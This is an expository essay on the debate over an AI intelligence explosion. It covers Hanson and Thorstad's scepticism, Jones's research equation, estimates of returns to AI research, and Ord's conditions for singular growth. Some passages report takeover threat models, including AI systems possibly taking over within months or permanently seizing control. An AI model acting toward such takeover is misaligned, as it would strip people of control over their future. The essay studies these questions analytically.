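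### A short period of lasting decisions

On this view, an intelligence explosion would require people and institutions to make decisions within a few years that normally take generations. Some of those decisions might be very hard to reverse, but the explosion would not settle the fate of the universe by itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pressure by imagining the last hundred years of history at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. In reality technology would accelerate much more than human deliberation, so they also imagine a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

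These decisions include who may command automated armies, what rights digital minds should have, and who may claim resources beyond Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim much of the solar system's energy and materials, then use them to dominate everyone else without fighting a war. Later it could send small probes with the machinery to start settlements around other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first claims might last indefinitely.

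They reject the idea that people can leave these questions to a superintelligent adviser. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power before any such adviser existed. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but once one country has won, it has little reason to share.

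They proposed an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval. They also proposed rules for resources in space that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and pointed out that the last significant one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

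## The case against runaway self-improvement

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion generally accept that AI already helps to improve AI, but they doubt that it helps enough to cause runaway self-improvement.

### Many small innovations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps its best results to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he argued that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history have been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

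Hanson cites three precedents for a faster way of growing taking over: humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming. The gains from farming and industry spread far beyond the people who started them, mainly, he argues, because information leaked easily. A leader also gains less when competitors share standards or need to buy from one another, and more when quality depends on a few crucial choices.

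Hanson thought that Engelbart's team had failed to pull ahead for a related reason, which was that effective tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Even a trip through time to see modern software would not have helped the team much. Similarly, he thought that capable minds consist mostly of accumulated knowledge, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If he was right about minds, a clever change of architecture would not suddenly make a machine much more capable.

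| Point of disagreement | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a mind powerful | A great deal of accumulated content | Mainly the design of the mind |
| Which precedents matter most | Farming and industry | The first animal brains and human brains |
| Whether a self-improving AI would build up a bigger advantage than a team of toolmakers | He saw no reason to think so | Yes, because its output would return sooner as an input |

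Today's language models support part of Hanson's view, since they needed an enormous amount of human writing to become capable. But they absorbed it through a fairly simple learning method, without anyone typing in the facts. A company can also copy a trained model with everything it has learned. Accumulated knowledge is therefore a weaker obstacle for a machine than it was for Engelbart's team. Hanson's historical argument also rests on only three cases, and in the earliest, one species did take over.

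### Machines that already help to build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Vinding argues that the loop of self-improvement is much older than AI. People have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and computers have long done calculations for chip designers that no human could do. He quotes a 2010 essay by the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam, who used the chip maker Intel as an example. Faster chips gave Intel's engineers faster computers, which ran better simulations and took over more of the design work, and this led to even faster chips. Intel improved itself this way for decades, yet its growth slowed as it became larger.

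The obvious reply, made in a reader's comment on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is that the dramatic change comes when humans drop out of the loop and it can run at full speed. One of Thorstad's own arguments supports this. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up but the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Intel's engineers belonged to the part that could not speed up, so the company's history is weak evidence about how a loop would behave without people.

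Vinding replies that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of something else, such as chips or energy. To get more of those, they would have to advance the whole economy, so the question becomes whether it can grow explosively. This is a good objection to unlimited growth, but a weaker one to a software explosion, which needs no new chips.

Thorstad makes a similar argument about bottlenecks and concludes that a single one would be enough to halt an explosion. His arithmetic doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since a process that can go only ten times faster still fits a decade of progress into a year. Researchers would also work on removing the bottleneck, though he is right that nobody can make mines, factories and power stations thousands of times more efficient overnight.

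He adds that growth eventually meets physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, forcing more energy through a circuit can overheat it, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Defenders of an explosion accept that growth must level off eventually, but these limits don't show that it will level off near human ability.

### Ideas that get harder to find

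Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that they will then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth would probably be too slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Defenders of an explosion therefore tend to assume singular growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months.

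Thorstad thinks that such a claim starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth has slowed and the population is now a little over 8 billion. This is a fair warning about extrapolating growth curves, though population has still grown about fivefold since 1900 despite the slowdown. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence also applies mainly to claims of thousandfold growth, and is a much weaker objection to Davidson and Houlden's forecast of several years of AI progress in one year.

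Thorstad's main empirical argument compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research could not escape this pattern, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

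From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* makes the same argument more boldly. It puts the probability of runaway self-improvement far below 0.01 per cent, on the grounds that every research field has reached diminishing returns. That is much too confident. In none of those fields did the discoveries take over the researchers' jobs, so we cannot learn from their history what happens when discoveries do. Even if each discovery is harder to make than the last, the rate of discovery can still rise if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

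#### Two readings of Moore's law

Thorstad's most important example is Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Bostrom had supported singular growth by supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that this assumption was false. He reports that the research effort needed to keep up the doublings rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

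But the corrected figures do not rule out an explosion. Research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, during the 43 years in which the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips themselves had done the research, with effort proportional to their number of transistors, growth would have accelerated even though each doubling was harder than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues more generally that this kind of feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

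Thorstad's argument against runaway self-improvement requires both that ideas become harder to find and that research ability grows far more slowly than the number of transistors.

### How much ability extra computing power buys

As evidence, Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

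Hanson's explanation, quoted in From the New World, is that tasks differ so widely in how much computing power they need that exponential growth in computing lets machines master them at a steady pace. This makes gradual automation plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Hanson has in mind a bell-shaped distribution, with many tasks near the middle, so machines could still master a large share of them in a fairly short time.

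A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, applies such returns to Good's argument. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows barely faster than linearly, even though every machine designs a better one. Good was therefore wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. According to the post, machine design very plausibly behaves like chess in this respect, but nobody knows.

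The evidence from games is hard to interpret because it depends on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Scores capped at 100 per cent, by contrast, cannot keep rising exponentially however good the machine becomes.

Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure that does grow exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR has since provided a candidate, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one of Anthropic's models had reached at least 16 hours on this measure. The later section on measurements examines this trend. The trend weakens Thorstad's claim that no such measure exists, but computing power was also growing exponentially,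 and completing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent. Defenders of an intelligence explosion still have to say what scale they mean and show that gains on it make AI proportionately better at AI research.

Thorstad finds the same gap in Chalmers's comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Turing also worked when the field was new and the easy ideas were still available, so his success is weak evidence about whether large gains will continue.

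The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that at some point later models will exceed people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI cannot surpass human ability, but it doesn't show how quickly improvement will follow.

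#### How wide the human range is

Many forecasts of a sudden jump place all humans close together on a scale of intelligence, so that a machine passes from the least able person to the most able almost at once. Vinding uses chess to question this view. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and he cites estimates that perfect play would score only about 3,600. Computers beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after their computing power had grown about a million-fold.

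Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game. AI has also moved through the range of human ability much faster in more recent cases. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in programming contests AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. A wide range of human ability therefore does not guarantee that AI will move through it slowly.

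### Good test results and hard research

By 2026 sceptics had real AI systems to argue about. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to progress faster than almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The next section examines his calculation.

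In his view, AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest. As Noahpinion summarises his case, OpenAI data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Keeping up the pace of progress also takes exponentially more computing power and money. Some of the gains from better AI may therefore only make up for problems getting harder. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, based on a model described in the next section.

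#### Who or what improves itself

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason why a model's test results might not reflect its research ability. Developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the kinds of output that lead to correct answers. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but not necessarily at the rest of research, such as deciding what is worth studying.

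Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. People at a company choose the tasks, the training methods and the signal that counts as success, so a model does not improve alone. To automate the loop fully, they would have to replace their own judgement with such a signal at every stage. He compares a fully automated loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because copies of one model share the same training and may keep repeating one another's mistakes.

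He relies on a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the research questions from researchers' unpublished papers and asked those researchers to assess the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed, and they used feedback badly. This is direct evidence of a missing skill, though it comes from only two case studies and concerns models from mid-2026.

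Patel replies that AI research closely resembles mathematics. In both, a computer can check many of the answers, and patience and wide reading lead to a lot of easy discoveries. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and about three years later a model reportedly solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic cites similarly rapid progress on CORE-Bench, which asks AI systems to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm its results. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale within fifteen months.

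Patel is probably right about much of the work, since an AI can easily check whether a program runs faster or a small model learns better. It is much harder to check whether a research question is worth months of a company's computing power. CORE-Bench doesn't test this, because someone else has already chosen the question and done the study. Salvaggio's objection is therefore strong against a claim that full automation has arrived, but weaker as a forecast. Self-improvement could also speed up without excluding people, since they could choose the directions while AI does everything else.

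#### Millions of copies

The physicist David Deutsch wrote that he saw no reason to single out AI as revolutionary, because the world already had billions of human minds. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* gives the usual reply that digital minds can be faster than brains, copy themselves and coordinate on one goal. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that the copies add as much as this suggests. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps the group solve many problems faster but does much less to expand the range of problems it can solve. On harder problems, the gains shrink very quickly and may stop.

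If this pattern continues, a company could not make up for a lack of insight by running more copies. But Naam extrapolates his curves to a billion agents from experiments with far fewer, and he admits that the data are thin. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That success counts against a low limit on what swarms can achieve, though one success doesn't show that they can produce breakthroughs repeatedly.

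The newest evidence favours defenders of the idea of runaway self-improvement. In November 2026, after Naam's first essay, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress (discussed in a later section). Salvaggio objects that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

### A future without a single winner

None of this implies that AI's capabilities will remain modest. Noahpinion leaves open whether an explosion is possible, but still predicts that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. It notes that AI's recent leap in mathematics took only about three years, yet people do not count it as an intelligence explosion. Hanson has argued that the world economy's growth rate may well increase greatly again.

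Sceptics of runaway self-improvement can also accept that our descendants might spread far into space. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Naam imagines that they might turn the whole solar system into a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use its energy. He imagines them doing the same at a hundred billion other stars and even spreading to other galaxies. Hanson, whose model of expanding alien civilisations appears in a later section, also takes expansion on this scale seriously.

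Naam differs from Yudkowsky and Bostrom over who would be in charge. He expects competition even inside a Matrioshka brain, because its resources would be vast but finite. Different patterns of information would evolve together, and some would live as parasites or partners of others. The speed of light would also delay communication between stars. His picture is closer to Moravec's than to Bostrom's, because the first AI would not determine how everyone uses the cosmic endowment.

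Thorstad thinks the argument that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take control is also weaker without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress gives rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to respond. Less powerful systems might be unable to cause a catastrophe even if they were trying to. If the danger is far off, future generations may also be better placed to deal with it.

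The last point is not safe to rely on, because gradual progress can still be fast. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Several AI systems could also displace people without any one of them defeating the others.

A competitive future would remove the danger that one badly designed AI decides everything, but it would make good values harder to secure. If competition favoured whoever expanded fastest, settlers who used resources for anything other than expansion would hold a shrinking share of the space civilisation occupied.

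## Does AI research repay itself fast enough?

Both sides accept that discoveries in AI get harder to make as the field advances, and that AI keeps getting better at making them. They disagree about which happens faster. Most recent models of self-improvement start from economists' standard equation for these two effects.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. Applied to AI software, it is:

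rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software efficiency, or how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. The rate of progress is the amount by which A rises per year. |
| L | The amount of research labour |
| δ (delta) | How productive each researcher is |
| λ (lambda) | How much additional labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because of duplicated work. |
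| β (beta) | How quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all. |

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of a century of progress in a decade has the same form. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 per cent. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency slows percentage growth by about 24 per cent.

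With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore slows whenever β is above 0. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Among people, this feedback takes generations because it depends on births, but an AI company can enlarge its research staff by running more copies of a program.

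### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company gets no more chips, δ × C^λ is constant, which gives the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ from the first section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Percentage growth speeds up if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. The extra labour from better software then more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next discovery.

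This condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If research effort doubles at regular intervals, efficiency eventually doubles r times per interval.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

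The AI systems in this model become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research ways to become more intelligent, and would presumably divide its effort between the two in whatever way worked best.

### An accelerating loop and a slowing one

Nobody knows λ or β precisely, but two invented cases show how much depends on them. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

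| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 6th doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| 11th doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total for the first ten | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

When β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last, so an endless series of doublings would fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. This is singular growth, and some limit must interrupt it. When β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and after ten doublings the pace has fallen to a quarter of its starting rate.

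Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) has recently been enough to improve AI by one numbered generation of GPT. A slowing loop can therefore still produce much better AI, though each generation takes longer.

When β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as many researcher-hours as the one before, and when β is 0.8 it takes about 2.3 times as many. Research gets harder in both cases, but each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so successive doublings come faster in the first case and slower in the second. Thorstad's evidence of rising effort would therefore rule out an explosion only if each doubling took more than twice the effort of the one before.

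#### A large jump without a runaway

Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. AI already works about ten times as fast as people, and it can work through nights and weekends. If a company replaced each of its researchers with an automated one and λ were 0.6, progress would immediately become about ten times faster.

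The pace of progress after that would depend on β. If β were 0.8, the pace would fall to about 2.6 times the original after ten doublings. A company could therefore make extremely fast progress in its first year of automation without starting a runaway process. Much of the case for a fast but limited acceleration depends on this distinction between a single large increase in research labour and a loop that keeps speeding up.

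The true value of λ could also be very different from 0.6. Ten researchers are more likely to duplicate one another's work than one researcher who thinks ten times as fast, so 0.6 may understate the benefit of speed. But Naam finds that the gains from adding AI agents shrink quickly, which suggests that 0.6 may be too high for large swarms. If β is 0.4, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers r from 1.5 to 0.75 and turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

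### What the data say about r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available evidence, including studies by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025). These studies found that steady progress in software, as in farming and chip-making, has required ever more research effort.

These studies imply that β is above 0, but not that r is below 1. The figures in the previous section give Moore's law an r of about 5, even though chip research clearly became harder.

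Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, assuming both are fairly steady. Both are hard to measure. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually work out how much AI has improved, subtract what the additional computing power explains, and attribute the rest to better software. One simple measure is the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 did, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

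Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of staff, computing power for experiments, and AI labour, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples each year. The table applies this assumption to each estimate of software progress they list.

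| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Initial training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Initial training, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

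Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r exactly on the borderline. The values in the last column cover much of the 0.4 to 3.6 range that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation. All of these values would be about 1.6 times higher if research effort had only doubled each year. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 is therefore reasonable, but so is 0.8, at which the loop would slow down.

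All these estimates also come from years when people did most of the research and computing power grew quickly. Some new methods work well only with more computing power, so r could be lower once the number of chips stops growing.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition that r is above 1 applies when AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, the loop is weaker. Suppose AI accounts for a share s of research effort, and AI and people can partly replace each other. Growth then speeds up only if r × s is above 1, so if r is 1.5, AI's share must be more than two-thirds.

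New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a stricter result by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. In their model, if the parts of invention that people still do are important enough, growth accelerates only if machines take over invention completely. This depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. If no amount of extra programming can make up for a shortage of good judgement about which experiments to run, the people who provide that judgement will hold everything else back.

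Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule, expressed in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further software improvements faster. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing ideas also directly affect the search for new ones, and in Jones's equation the elasticity of this effect is 1 − β. If β is 0.4, the direct effect is 0.6 and the total is 1, so growth is exponential. If the total is above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining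 acceleration. If the total is below 1, the acceleration dies out.

The rule can also take this form:

r × (how much capability raises research effort) × (how much efficiency raises capability) > 1

In a fully automated loop, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. Today they multiply to less than 1, because people and experiments still supply much of the effort.

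### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that each doubling of software efficiency raises it by the same amount. Since they set r at 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself. They calculate that research productivity would therefore have to rise by about 15 per cent per point.

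Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Switching to it would therefore have had to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has measured whether it did, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8, and studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half of the 15 per cent required.

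They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making people faster at their tasks also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Both points strengthen the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

This conclusion depends as much on an uncertain estimate of r as on the survey. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 per cent per point. The 9 per cent figure would then be high enough.

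#### Signs that it is getting stronger

The gain of 9 per cent per point is an average over 16 points, so the gain could have risen steadily from 3 per cent to 15 per cent over the period. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Anthropic compared how well people and Claude make decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models that Anthropic released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, so the current share could still be small. The companies produced these figures themselves, but both suggest that AI is becoming more useful in AI research.

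#### How much of the research budget AI would need

Spending offers another way to estimate the strength of the loop. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input shows roughly how much adding more of that input would help. If a tenth of the budget goes to AI workers, for instance, 10 per cent more AI labour would raise total research effort by about 1 per cent.

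On the figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, an extra ECI point is worth about as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. To raise total research effort by 15 per cent per point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI workers, and virtually all of it at the lower end of that range. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what the companies spend on this now.

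### Why Naam thinks the loop is much weaker

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calculation with the 9 per cent figure implies that less than a doubling would be enough. He credits Cunningham and colleagues' model for his chart of the loop's strength, so the estimates probably differ mainly because he puts different numbers into it.

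If their r and their ECI relationship are kept, Naam's range implies that research productivity rises by about 1.5 to 3 per cent per ECI point. Over 16 points, AI would have made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported a similar gain, saying that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that gain accumulated over the same 16 points, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's estimate. Much of the gap between the estimates could therefore depend on whether Anthropic's staff or the workers in METR's survey are more representative of AI research.

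Naam's estimate is more convincing as a description of the present than as a forecast. If AI now supplies a fifth of research effort, full automation would by itself make the loop five times stronger. He answers that even fully autonomous AI would face diminishing returns. That is true, but the equation already includes them through β, and automation could still push a loop past the threshold if λ is larger than β. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

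### What rising costs prove

According to Noahpinion's summary of work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

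Harder ideas make an explosion less likely, but this finding mostly confirms that β is above 0, which models that produce an explosion also assume. Spending can also rise for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of ideas. When companies compete for the same researchers, salaries go up without any increase in research, so Cunningham and colleagues would adjust spending for changes in the prices of labour and computing power before using it to measure effort. They add that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

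### Better at research, or better at everything

For a self-improvement loop to work, AI only has to get better at the skills used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved at their usual pace, perhaps because AI lacked data about messier kinds of work. Narrow acceleration is most likely in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and much of mathematics.

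The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes a thousand times as efficient, the other still uses as much computing power, so total efficiency only about doubles. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

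In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that great skill in mathematics and coding would carry over to most other jobs. He compares an AI industry that excels mainly at these subjects to a country that trains its people in mathematics and tries to get rich by selling mathematical advice. He suspects that more intelligent people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a special set of general tricks, so AI would have to learn many subjects one at a time. This question is one of his oldest disagreements with Yudkowsky.

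Hanson's argument is a better objection to a sudden transformation of the economy than to a software explosion, which needs little beyond good AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and other systems could then apply that discovery to almost any subject.

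### Money as an additional loop

The estimates above leave out the money that better AI earns, which can buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger model, where it adds to the strength of the software loop. AI progress could then accelerate even if software improvements alone did not speed up further research enough. This acceleration would be slower because it would depend on sales, investment and construction.

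Estimating this loop requires five more elasticities, and there is especially little evidence linking AI capability to economic output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for much of their spending, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

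### Data that could narrow the range

AI companies could provide much of the missing evidence. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each new model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns are how fast software efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI models contribute to research. To test how well labour and computing power can replace each other, they would ideally give research teams random amounts of both. They also suggest the much cheaper step of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing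 power, and with both.

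## How time, computing power and data limit the loop

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain went straight back into research. In practice, a company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before the model can help build the next one. Ord calls the duration of one loop the generation time. He argues that whether growth can be singular depends more on the generation time than on the size of each gain.

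### Improvement in rounds

If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any future date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date must also be finite, however large the gains are.

In the smooth equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, capability A reaches infinity at a definite date when p = 2. If improvement comes in separate rounds, the equivalent rule adds A² to A each round. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after five rounds. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite. A loop with returns to research above 1 can therefore accelerate for as long as it runs without reaching a singularity.

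Growth can be singular only if infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough that their total length is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get shorter, but they fail the condition because their sum eventually passes any number of years.

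Capability must also keep rising past every level, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. It is much easier to meet, since even successive gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold, so even enormous gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

### The shortest possible round

Solomonoff's model, as Ord retells it, meets both conditions. Speed doubles in every round, and the rounds last two years, one year, six months and so on, adding up to four years.

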